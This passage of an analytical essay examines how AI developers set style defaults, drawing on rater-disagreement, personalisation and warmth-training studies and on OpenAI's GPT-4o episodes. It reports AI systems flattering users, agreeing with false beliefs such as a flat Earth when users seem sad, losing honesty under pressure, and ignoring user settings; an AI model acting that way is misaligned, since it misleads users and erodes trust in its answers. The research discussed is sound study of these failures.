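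When rules conflict or don't cover a case, a rater's own taste can also decide the vote, even though the task is officially to apply a rule. Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles and used GPT-4o to judge which of two responses each principle favoured. In two public datasets, principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. For some other pairs, no principle favoured either response, so raters could choose as they liked. A house style has similar conflicts, as when one rater gives more weight to "thorough" in "thorough but efficient" and another to "efficient". It also has gaps, and OpenAI's style section, for example, did not cover the waving-hand emoji.

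A developer can rewrite unclear rules until graders agree. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* with 56 rules adapted from the 2023 version of Claude's constitution. Five AI models judged whether responses in real conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for a few, in more than 85%. Unanimity is a demanding standard, though. Five graders who each independently departed from a shared verdict 13% of the time would also fail to be unanimous in about half of all cases.

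The researchers then had a model reword five of the most disputed rules. Disagreement, now measured between 12 ways of interpreting each rule, fell close to zero. For example, the model changed "must discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty" to "must not promote or condone" these things. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning. But advice on sleep that never mentions torture satisfies the new version, while graders could reasonably disagree about whether it satisfies the original. The researchers acknowledge that rewording can change a rule's meaning, and that consistent ratings may not match what the rule's author intended.

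Suppose a developer replaced the style rule "use bullet points judiciously" with "use no more than five bullet points". Raters would agree almost perfectly, since they would only have to count. But they would also have to approve five pointless bullets and reject a bulleted packing list of six items. The vaguer rule leads to more disagreement but keeps raters focused on its purpose. A developer might reasonably prefer it, but then shouldn't treat every disagreement between raters as a mistake.

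He and colleagues also left the rules unchanged and told all the graders how to interpret them, for instance narrowly or broadly. This usually reduced disagreement, though the effect varied by rule. A developer could do the same for "judiciously" by telling raters to allow a list only if a reader would otherwise have to reread the text. Raters would still have to imagine that reader, but they would all be answering the same question.

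Raters also have to interpret OpenAI's newer principle, that style should adapt to what people prefer. To apply it to the two sleep answers, they would need to know something about the person who asked. If the conversation contained no clues, the rater who likes prose and the rater who likes lists could each assume the user shared their taste, and they would disagree again.

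## What a single default costs users whose tastes differ

A rater who does not know what a user likes may assume that the user shares the rater's taste, and a developer who sets one default for everybody risks making the same mistake with millions of people. The harm depends on how many users would prefer another style and how many of them get it. A default that 10% of users dislike can do more harm than one that 40% dislike, if nearly all of the 40% change it and none of the 10% know that they can.

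### Different people or different tasks

A 60-to-40 vote for prose is possible even if no one always wants lists. Every user might want prose for six questions in ten, such as how to comfort a friend, and lists for the rest, such as what to pack for a camping trip.

If people's tastes differ, each person needs a setting, which they may only have to change once. But if the format people prefer depends on the task, a permanent setting would be wrong for everyone part of the time. In that case, a default of prose for comforting someone and lists for packing would suit everybody without anyone having to change it.

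To find out which is true, researchers need several people to judge the same question and each person to judge many questions. Community Alignment, a Meta dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), meets both requirements. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median participant made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 questions. But the researchers wanted answers that expressed different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone struggling with a loss, so the dataset can't show directly how much people differ over lists or emoji.

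Some apparent differences between tasks come from the instructions to raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a dataset in which raters explained their choices in writing. Words about length appeared in 38.0% of the explanations for coding answers and 31.3% of those for general questions. The researchers think the share was higher for coding probably because the guidelines for code told raters to check whether an answer had enough comments. The count doesn't show whether raters wanted longer or shorter answers.

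### How much tastes vary

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to rate the importance of various chatbot qualities from 0 to 100. Participants largely agreed about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, whose average ratings were 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16 points. They agreed much less about creativity and about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values. Ratings for reflecting their values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26 points.

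PRISM participants also described their ideal chatbot in their own words. Professionalism and "humanness" were both common themes, and they can call for different replies when a user types "Hello". PRISM can't test preferences about length, the most common cause of disputes between raters, because the researchers told the chatbots to keep every reply to 50 words or fewer. The limit also left little room for headings or lists.

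Two years later, 530 of the participants returned for a direct test of personalisation. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each talked to four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which. The table shows how often participants preferred each version's first reply. If the versions did not differ, each would have won 25% of the time.

| Version | Chosen first |
|---|---|
| Trained on this person's earlier ratings | 31.8% |
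| Trained on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% |
| Standard model | 22.0% |
| Model with a written profile of this person in its prompt | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement over the standard model came from pooling everyone's ratings. Individual training added 3.3 percentage points, on the edge of statistical significance. After a full conversation, people ranked the two trained versions first at rates that did not differ significantly.

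This is some evidence that a well-chosen common style can satisfy most people nearly as well as a personal one. But the test put personalisation at a disadvantage, because the median PRISM participant had made only 19 comparisons, all involving very short replies, which is little data for learning someone's taste. A better method with more data might find larger differences.

Participants tended to share a preference for longer first replies. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of choosing a reply by 1.57. But average first replies ranged only from 262 to 355 characters, or roughly 45 to 60 words, so people who want more than 45 words may still find 350 too many.

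The average can also depend on who takes part. Kirk, Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which Reddit users preferred informal answers while PRISM participants disliked them. A developer who asked only one of these groups would choose the wrong tone for the other.

Larger samples alone do not solve this. The French government runs compar:IA, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected over 250,000 votes by February 2026, and that about 89% of its data was in French. Because visitors need no account and give no personal details, the votes can show which answer wins, but not whether the same people are in the minority each time or whether that minority is mostly older people or students. Termignon and colleagues also warn that visitors may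 favour answers that are longer, sound more confident or use more emoji, even when the information is no better.

A default for each country would probably leave much of the disagreement in place. Before building Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the same five countries. People within each country differed widely in the values they wanted answers to express. The survey did not cover formatting, but people within a country probably disagree about that too.

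The same researchers drew four answers at a time from 21 language models and found that, in 60–80% of cases, none of the four expressed traditional values or none expressed values centred on security. Raters who wanted such an answer could not choose it. Asking one model to write four deliberately different answers at once raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. The same problem applies to style. A developer who wants to know how many people like prose has to show them some, because votes can't reveal that preference if both answers in every pair use lists.

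Tastes seem fairly durable. Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants the descriptions of an ideal chatbot they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. A person's general wish for a professional tone may therefore last for years, even if their choices between particular answers vary from day to day.

### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Some users protested within hours, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers a few days later (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*).

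In a post that 9to5Mac quoted, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to make GPT-5's personality warmer, but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". He added that OpenAI needed "more per-user customization of model personality", which VentureBeat described as a possible long-term solution to people's strong attachments to particular models. The difficulty was that some users were fighting to keep a manner that Altman thought most others disliked.

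According to OpenAI (2026), the people who wanted GPT-4o back preferred its conversational style and warmth, and needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model. The company said their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose base styles such as "Friendly" and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. Fortune (2026) reported that some users were still unhappy and felt GPT-5.2 was not on the same wavelength, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged close relationships with the chatbot. A warmth control can change a model's tone without restoring everything people liked about the previous model.

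Two studies examined posts with the hashtag #keep4o on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it, mostly for work. Many users also objected to losing the choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026.

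These posts show why people objected, but not how many users did. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. Someone who was happy with GPT-5, or hadn't noticed the change, had no reason to use the hashtag, so collecting more posts under it would still miss them.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers a wider range of opinion. It compares Reddit posts about OpenAI's models before and after each release. After GPT-5 came out, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5. Opinion partly recovered with GPT-5.1, mainly because complaints about GPT-5 became less common. But Rahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users do not represent all chatbot users, and many of the complaints were about broken writing or coding routines and worse performance rather than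 tone.

OpenAI's own figure suggests that few users wanted GPT-4o, but it is also hard to interpret. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users, or 100,000 in every 100 million, chose the model each day. OpenAI seems to have counted all users, although it had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, who had to select it themselves. Some people who had preferred GPT-4o may also have grown used to its successors or stopped using ChatGPT. The figure is therefore probably well below the share of users who would have liked GPT-4o's style as their default.

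The episode also showed that changing a default can hurt users for reasons other than taste. People had learned how to phrase requests for GPT-4o and had built routines around its answers. When OpenAI switched models, they lost that work, even if they would have been equally happy with either model at the start. A developer who changes a default should consider this loss even if the new style suits more people.

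### How users can get another style

The simplest way to override a default is to ask. A user who writes "no lists, please" can expect the next answer to be in prose, but will usually have to ask again in a new conversation. Instructions can be saved so the user doesn't have to repeat the request. Claude's apps also have a separate feature for choosing a writing style, as Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic lets Claude mention these settings to people who might benefit from them, which could help users who would never open the menu.

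ChatGPT's base styles and controls for warmth and emoji take even less effort, since users do not have to describe what they want. A preset suits someone who wants a generally friendlier chatbot, but a user who likes warm conversation and dry explanations of science would probably still have to write an instruction.

OpenAI's adaptive style partly depends on inferring users' preferences from memory, which requires nothing from the user. This helps only if the model identifies the preference correctly and then follows it.

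*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in AI models acting as personal assistants. An AI system played four users based on characters from two American television comedies. Each user had preferences on 14 matters, including tone, length and when the assistant could act without asking, and these could differ between work and private life. Over 99 sessions covering four months, the users reacted to what the assistant did but never stated their preferences outright.

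Models without memory chose the user's preferred setting 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. The best kind of memory, a running file of notes that the model read in full, raised this to 59.2%. Three systems that searched stored conversations did no better than models without memory. They tended to retrieve what the user and assistant had done together but miss the user's objections to how the assistant had done it.

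Models sometimes failed to follow a user's preference even after selecting the right setting. When the researchers told the models exactly what each user wanted, the models nearly always selected it. An AI grader judged that 95% of the resulting replies followed the preference well for most settings, but only 60% did for the five hardest, which included short answers and hidden reasoning. Answering briefly often requires a model to give up a strong habit. One model selected the setting that hid its reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

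The users were fictional, so these percentages may not hold for real people. Each test was also a short session, so it is unclear whether a model would keep to a request for prose over a long conversation. Anthropic can add a reminder to a user's message in long conversations to help Claude keep to Anthropic's instructions, so it evidently considers drift a risk. A model may also drift from a user's request for short answers, and the user then has to notice and repeat the request.

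### How many users leave a default alone

OpenAI lists ChatGPT's style controls in its release notes but not how many people change them. Research on other choices suggests that many people would keep a default they would not have chosen themselves.

In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of an American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86% among these employees and 49% among those hired shortly before, who had to sign up themselves. In an online experiment published in 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. 82% agreed when donation was the default, 42% when they had to opt in, and 79% when they had to choose without a default.

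People may keep a chatbot's default style for some of the same reasons they keep other defaults. Changing a setting takes effort, people may read a default as a recommendation, and some never notice that they have a choice. A user who has only seen bulleted answers may not realise that the chatbot can also write paragraphs.

People may be more likely to change a chatbot's style than a pension default, because asking for prose takes three words, while joining a savings plan involves forms and money. A pension default is also easy to forget, whereas an unwanted emoji may appear in every reply. But a mild annoyance may never seem worth correcting. Without figures from developers, any estimate of how many users change the style is a guess, and the share probably differs between people who chat daily and people who ask one question a month.

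### The cost in numbers

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, of whom 50 want prose, 30 want lists and 20 don't mind. If a tenth of the users who dislike the default change it, a prose default leaves 27 users with a format they don't want and a list default leaves 45, so prose is the better default.

If the model also infers what users want from their past conversations and gets half of the remaining cases right, the average number of ill-served users falls to 13.5 under the prose default and 22.5 under the list default.

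| Users ill served, out of 100 | Prose default | List default |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the setting | 30 | 50 |
| A tenth of dissatisfied users change it | 27 | 45 |
| The model also corrects a fifth of the remaining cases | 21.6 | 36 |
| The model instead corrects half of the remaining cases | 13.5 | 22.5 |

In this example, a list default with good inference serves fewer people poorly than a prose default with no inference. Making the style easier to change can therefore matter more than choosing the most popular default. It also makes a bad choice of default less serious, because the gap between the two defaults shrinks from 20 users to nine.

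It may be too optimistic to assume that half of the cases are corrected. In the tests by Li and colleagues, models without memory chose wrongly 50.4% of the time, and the best memory reduced this by 9.6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The table includes that rate for comparison. Models may do better on a simple preference for prose, because choices about expression were easier for them than choices about how to ask for information.

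Counting users also treats every disappointment as equal. Suppose the people who want lists use the chatbot for instructions while cooking or repairing a bicycle, and a paragraph bothers them twice as much as a list bothers the others. If a tenth of dissatisfied users change the setting, total dissatisfaction is 27 × 2 = 54 under the prose default and 45 under the list default, so lists become the better default even though fewer users prefer them. A majority vote doesn't measure how much people mind, so a developer would have to ask about that as well as which answer they prefer.

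If these users want lists only for instructions, a default that depends on the task would serve them better than either single default. The 50 users who like prose might also want lists for recipes. Much of the cost in the table would then come from using one format for different tasks, and the developer could remove that part without learning anything about individual users.

### What personalisation costs

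The table leaves out users whom the model served well until it guessed wrong. Let m be the number of users who would prefer another style, c the share of them who change the setting, and i the share of the remaining cases that the model corrects. Let s be the number who actively like the default, and w the share of those whom the model wrongly switches to another style. Then:

ill-served users = m × (1 − c) × (1 − i) + s × w

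Under the prose default, m is 30 and s is 50. If the model corrects half of the remaining cases but also gives lists to one in ten of the people who like prose, another five users are poorly served and the total rises from 13.5 to 18.5. If it wrongly switches more than 27% of the people who like prose, the inference does more harm than good. Under the list default, the threshold is 75% of the people who like lists, so the model should be more careful about departing from a default when that default is better.

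Such mistakes are common when people want different things in different settings. Li and colleagues gave their fictional users different preferences for work and private life in 18 of 56 cases. In about 27% of these cases, a model with the note file applied a preference from one setting to the other. For example, one user wanted the assistant to handle one task at a time in private life. The assistant recorded this as a general rule and followed it at work, where the user wanted related tasks grouped together. The note file helped models keep up when users changed their minds but made them slightly worse at telling the two settings apart.

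People's behaviour can also mislead a model. *PRISM-X* recorded which chatbot each participant spoke to first and which ones they wrote to most. These measures matched participants' stated favourites only about 30–39% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. A long exchange may mean that someone is enjoying the conversation or is still trying to get a usable answer. Direct reports were also imperfect. When participants both ranked and scored the same four conversations, the two methods gave the same favourite in 68.8% of cases.

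A written profile can also make answers worse. Participants in *PRISM-X* chose the standard model more often than the version with their profile in its prompt. The version with the profile gave shorter replies, which explains much of the result, and *PRISM-X* used small models with simple prompts. Better systems may avoid this problem, but giving a model information about a user doesn't guarantee a style the user likes.

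Adaptation also makes a chatbot less predictable. If two colleagues ask the same question and one gets a table while the other gets an essay, they may have trouble comparing what they learned. A teacher who shows a class how to use a chatbot can't be sure that students will see similar answers at home. When the style changes, users may not know whether the developer updated the model or the chatbot inferred something new about them. Users can check and reverse a visible setting more easily than an automatic change.

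Adapting style to each user requires data about them, but how much depends on the method. A saved preference for prose reveals very little. A system that infers the same preference may need months of conversations, including unrelated ones about health or family. The individually trained model in *PRISM-X* needed only ten learned units of input for each person, far less than a written profile. But these units are lists of numbers that nobody can read, so a user who disagreed with them could not correct them.

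*PRISM-X* participants gave an acceptability rating of 74.2 out of 100 to methods that rely on what people deliberately tell the system, such as stated preferences or ratings of answers. Methods that infer preferences from other information averaged 52.5. Participants saw the use of chat history as helpful but thought it gave them less control. They were least comfortable with systems that used psychological traits or physical responses.

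Developers could therefore ask users about style more often instead of guessing. A chatbot might show a new user the same short answer as prose and as a list, then let the user pick one, choose "no preference" or skip the question. If this led 55% of dissatisfied users to choose the style they wanted, the number still dissatisfied would be 13.5 under the prose default and 22.5 under the list default. Those numbers would be the same if a tenth of dissatisfied users changed the setting and the model corrected half of the rest, but asking avoids wrong guesses and doesn't require storing conversations.

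People seem willing to describe their tastes when asked. Although 92% of returning *PRISM-X* participants said their old descriptions still fitted, 46.8% edited them when given the chance. But they were paid to take part, and ordinary users may skip a question that delays their first answer. Asking about every trait would soon annoy users, so a developer would do best to ask about the few that users notice often and disagree about most, such as length and lists.

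## Where style rules also decide questions of honesty, care and fairness

Asking users which style they want works well when style affects only their enjoyment, but less well when it also changes what they believe or do. A user might happily choose a warmer chatbot without knowing that it will correct fewer of their mistakes.

A rule is purely one of style if changing it would not affect the reader's beliefs, decisions or standing, even if the reader much prefers one version. Beliefs include how sure the reader is. Decisions are what the reader then does, such as calling a doctor. Standing is whether the reader gets the same respect as anyone else and can use the answer as easily.

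Almost no rule would pass this test if it were applied literally, because any emoji might change somebody's mood. The relevant effects are those that a developer could foresee and that would recur across many users.

A rule can fail this test even when raters disagree about it only as a matter of taste. For example, raters who all know that the Earth is round may differ over whether they prefer a gentle or a blunt correction of the claim that it is flat. But a user who believes the claim might read the gentle correction as agreement.

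### Emoji, hedging, swearing and refusals

A waving-hand emoji after "Hello" is fine for most readers, since it conveys no facts and affects no decision. An emoji that carries information is different. If a guide to wild mushrooms used only red and green circles to distinguish poisonous mushrooms from safe ones, it would endanger readers who cannot tell red from green.

Hedging is more than a matter of style because it can change what readers do. Someone told that a mole is "probably harmless" may book an appointment that they would skip if told it was "harmless". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructed the model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does. It ranked confident answers above hedged ones if the answers were right, and below them if the answers were wrong.

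How much a model should hedge therefore depends on how often it is right. Suppose a missing hedge on a wrong answer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary hedge on a right one. If the model is right with probability p, it should drop the hedge only when p > 9(1 − p), that is, when p exceeds 90%. OpenAI ranked the outcomes but didn't say how much worse one is than another, and mistakes surely matter more for a drug dose than for a film's release date.

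By default, OpenAI preferred hedges such as "I think" to percentages. These phrases sound more natural, but they can leave two readers with very different beliefs. In the 1950s the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant by "a serious possibility" in a report they had all approved, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Swearing is usually acceptable if the user has asked for it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants rap lyrics about cats with a swear word in every line, and nobody is misled or demeaned if the model writes them. A slur would demean someone even if the user enjoyed it.

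The tone of a refusal can also affect whether the user is treated with respect. OpenAI approved "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content", followed by an offer of a milder scene, but faulted "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" because it might sound judgmental. The second reply implies that the user did something shameful.

Tone may also affect the user's decisions. In another example, a user asks whether it is bad to take fentanyl twice a week. The compliant and faulted replies both warn of the danger, but the faulted one begins by saying that the model cannot "in good conscience" endorse this, and it doesn't say where to find help. A user who feels condemned might stop asking. Finding out how often that happens would take research rather than a vote among raters.

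### Is "Love humanity" a style?

OpenAI retired the rule "Love humanity", which it had placed in the Spec's section on style. Mowshowitz objects that the rule states a value, and he would have given it more authority instead. He also sees a widening contrast with Anthropic's constitution, which emphasises character, while OpenAI's document relies on rules of action.

The old text supports much of his objection. In one example, a user asks "Should I be nice to my friend?" and allows only "yes" or "no". OpenAI marked "no" as a violation. A one-word answer has hardly any tone, so the rule must have been about the advice. The same section required the model to treat all demographics equally, which concerns people's standing. But it also included an example of accepting a compliment gracefully, which is closer to manners.

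The best reply to Mowshowitz is that a value doesn't need to be in the section on tone if it appears elsewhere in the document. According to Newsroom America, the new Spec defines care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. A model that followed these principles would still not advise anyone to be unkind to a friend.

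OpenAI also has a reason not to make love of humanity a goal for its models. A model that acted on its own idea of what is good for humanity might override the person it was working for. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously.

An example about grief shows how far this argument holds. A user's father died last year, and their friends seem tired of hearing about it. The compliant and faulted replies both suggest therapy and journaling. The faulted one adds that the friends probably are tired of it, and that the user can either keep dwelling on the loss or move on. The new principle of care rules out these additions without any instruction to love humanity.

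The reply is less convincing for unforeseen situations. A defender of the old rule could argue that a model trained to care about people would handle them better than one trained only on specific duties. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on the duties alone and another on both the duties and the value, then comparing them on cases that neither text covers.

Even if the deletion turns out to be harmless, OpenAI chose the wrong label, because under the new Spec style adapts to what people prefer. A user's preference for brisk answers is a good reason to drop the small talk, but not to care less about what happens to that user.

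### Do warmer models make more mistakes?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether a change of tone can alter the content of answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 user-shared conversations in a warmer style. GPT-4o was told to keep the facts and not to add emoji or new formatting. The researchers then trained Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies.

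Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, medical knowledge and conspiracy theories. The figures below come from the version of their paper published in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
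| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task, so an extra seven points is a large increase. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for plain questions. In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model sympathises and then agrees.

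Any further training might damage a model, so the researchers ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

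The most important check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, also tended to increase errors, but less consistently.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation. They built a similar dataset of 15,870 conversations and trained three small models on it, once with warm replies and once with the original ones. Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. They conclude that the main problem was a mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests.

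Three of their tests, on trivia, misconceptions and medical knowledge, were also in the Oxford study. Across these tests and all three models, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points after warm training and 6.3 points after training on the original replies. But this result depends heavily on one model, DeepSeek-R1. For the other two, the losses were 6.2 points with warm replies and 5.0 with the original ones.

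A mismatch alone does not explain why the cold models in the Oxford study did so well, since they learned from the same conversations. But both comparisons have weaknesses. Cold replies may differ from warm ones in more than warmth, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. In the newer study, the warm replies differ from the originals in tone, but they were also rewritten, which might have improved or harmed them in other ways. A fairer comparison would have the same model rewrite every reply in a neutral tone.

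Shi and colleagues also used only models with about eight billion parameters, which may be easier to damage than larger ones. Their sycophancy test could not have shown much further harm, because the models gave the agreeable answer at least 93% of the time before training.

Their next experiment suggests that warmth may affect honesty more than knowledge. They trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. One version was warm throughout, and the other matched its tone to the task, such as being direct about mathematics and warm about emotional problems. This time, warm training changed accuracy on the three shared tests by at most three points. But it lowered honesty, measured partly by whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

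| Model | Honesty before training | After warm training | After training with tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The honesty test had only 125 items, so the seven-point gap for DeepSeek could be chance. The researchers also did not train a version without any change of tone on this smaller dataset. Still, all three models became less honest after warm training, and all three did better with varied tone. A "be warm" rule is therefore riskier when it applies to every conversation than when it applies only to those that call for warmth.

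Warmth might also make models more compliant with harmful requests, although Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models became less safe after general warmth training. It suggests this may happen because models represent warmth and compliance in similar ways internally, so training that increases one also increases the other. The overlap was high in Llama-3.1-8B but already low in Mistral and Qwen, so this explanation probably fits some models better than others.

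A colder default would not solve the problem. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in long conversations. In 390 scenarios the danger was excessive agreement, while in 110 the user deserved some validation. With an ordinary system prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt that put accuracy first made every model less sycophantic, but the models more often failed to validate users who deserved it. About half of these new failures were severe.

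### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was partly meant to improve its default personality. ChatGPT began to flatter users and validate their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later.

In its accounts of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

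Ibrahim and colleagues cite this reversal as a sign that the trade-off they found already occurs in real products. But the causes differed, since the researchers changed the tone of training examples, while OpenAI rewarded user approval. The episode is better evidence that user approval is a poor guide to rules that affect beliefs. Users can judge whether they enjoy an answer, but they may enjoy one that wrongly agrees with them because they haven't noticed the error.

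### Adapting tone but not facts

OpenAI's 2026 Spec guards against this by letting a model infer a user's taste in style but requiring an explicit request before the model gives up objectivity.

An example in the 2025 Spec shows that a model can keep a light tone and avoid lecturing without agreeing with a false claim. When a user insists that the Earth is flat, the compliant reply is "Scientific consensus says otherwise, but I'm not here to persuade you!" That version's rule against sycophancy allowed the model to empathise with a user's reasons for a belief, as long as the facts in its answer did not depend on how the user had phrased the question.

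The safeguard fails if a change of tone brings other changes with it. A model might infer from months of affectionate messages that a user likes warmth, and then also become more agreeable without being asked. In a related case, OpenAI found in 2025 that memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

Brevity can mislead by omission. If a user with high blood pressure usually likes short answers, a model might answer their question about coffee without warning that caffeine can raise blood pressure, even though the user never asked it to leave out safety information.

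Developers could check for this by asking a model the same questions from accounts whose past conversations were affectionate, terse or formal. The greetings and sentence lengths may differ, but the claims, important warnings and degree of confidence should not.

### Politeness in different cultures

A default tone can also be unfair to people whose idea of politeness differs from the developer's. Part of the problem is easy to miss in English, because "you" is correct for both a child and a judge. In German, a chatbot has to choose between the familiar "du" and the formal "Sie". Japanese and Korean verb endings show how formal or respectful the speaker is being. Developers who tell an assistant to sound like a colleague therefore have to decide how formal that is in each language.

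Linguists disagree about how far the same principles explain politeness across cultures. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, whose work Ibrahim and colleagues draw on, treated politeness largely as a way to protect people's self-image, for example by avoiding direct contradiction. Sachiko Ide argued that in Japanese, politeness often consists of using the form a relationship requires, whatever the speaker hopes to achieve. A model could soften every correction and still be rude to a Japanese reader if it used the wrong verb ending.

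Under the new Spec, a model should follow relevant social norms by default, but it has to work out whose norms are relevant. Guessing from a user's apparent background can itself be disrespectful. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI faulted a model that saw a user in traditional clothing on video and suggested recipes from the culture it inferred. OpenAI also faulted a model that switched to a Nepalese accent when a user asked about Mount Everest.

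Language can be a useful but unreliable clue to where a user lives. In another of OpenAI's examples, the model tells a user in the United States that some people have used the phrase "all lives matter" to reject the Black Lives Matter movement, but leaves this out when a user asks a similar question in Korean. Leaving it out is sensible for most users in Seoul, but a Korean speaker in Los Angeles might have wanted to know.

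Measurements of warmth don't yet settle what is fair across cultures. Shi and colleagues found that people gave the same text very different scores for empathy, although they usually agreed on which of two answers was more empathetic. That agreement shows which answer is warmer but doesn't show how much warmth each reader wants. The researchers also warn that their automatic graders learned mainly from English texts and may not work for other languages or cultures.

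### Readers who need a particular format

Many blind people use a screen reader, which turns text into speech or braille. If an application codes headings and lists properly, the screen reader can announce how many items a list has and let the reader jump from one heading to the next. A bold line that only looks like a heading does not allow such jumps.

Screen readers usually read the names of emoji aloud, so "Hello" followed by a waving hand becomes "Hello, waving hand". One emoji is a small nuisance, but an emoji before every item in a long list is a bigger one. If an application does not convert Markdown into formatting, some users will also hear the asterisks.

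Format can matter just as much to people who read with difficulty. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, recommends short blocks of text and clear headings for readers with cognitive and learning disabilities. A dense paragraph that one reader finds more personal may be nearly unusable for another. This guidance covers web content in general, so developers would still need to test a chatbot's defaults with disabled readers.

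These readers can ask for a different format, and an application could save the request. But a majority vote for prose is a weak reason to make them ask, because other people's enjoyment matters less than these readers' ability to use the answer. In some of Claude's prompts, Anthropic allowed lists only when they were "essential" for clarity, which depends on who is reading.

### Which rules need more than taste

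A developer can decide some rules by taste, such as whether headings are capitalized, whether a greeting ends with an emoji, and whether an explanation sounds dry or enthusiastic when the facts are the same. Swearing is also a matter of taste if the user has asked for it and it demeans nobody. If the developer picks the less popular option, some users will be mildly annoyed until they change it.

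A rule on hedging should depend on how often the model is right and how much harm its mistakes cause. A rule on warmth needs tests with users who are sad or mistaken, and a rule on refusals needs evidence about what people do after the model refuses. Rules on headings, lists and emoji need tests with people who use screen readers or find reading hard.

Many style rules also govern honesty, care or fairness, and would be clearer if the developer split them. "Be warm", for example, could become two rules: a default to sound friendly, which the model drops when a user seems to want something brisker, and a requirement to correct false beliefs and include important warnings in any tone. The second rule belongs with the rules on honesty, which the model cannot relax based on a preference it has only inferred.

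## Whether a developer may settle the matter by its own decision

Once a developer has put honesty and care into separate rules, it still has to choose a default for what remains, such as whether a short answer comes as prose or as a list. The case for letting the company choose alone has five premises:

1. Questions of taste have no correct answer.
2. Every reply must have some style.
3. A consistent style is more useful than an inconsistent one.
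4. Whoever issues a product may choose its style.
5. Users who dislike the style can change it or leave.

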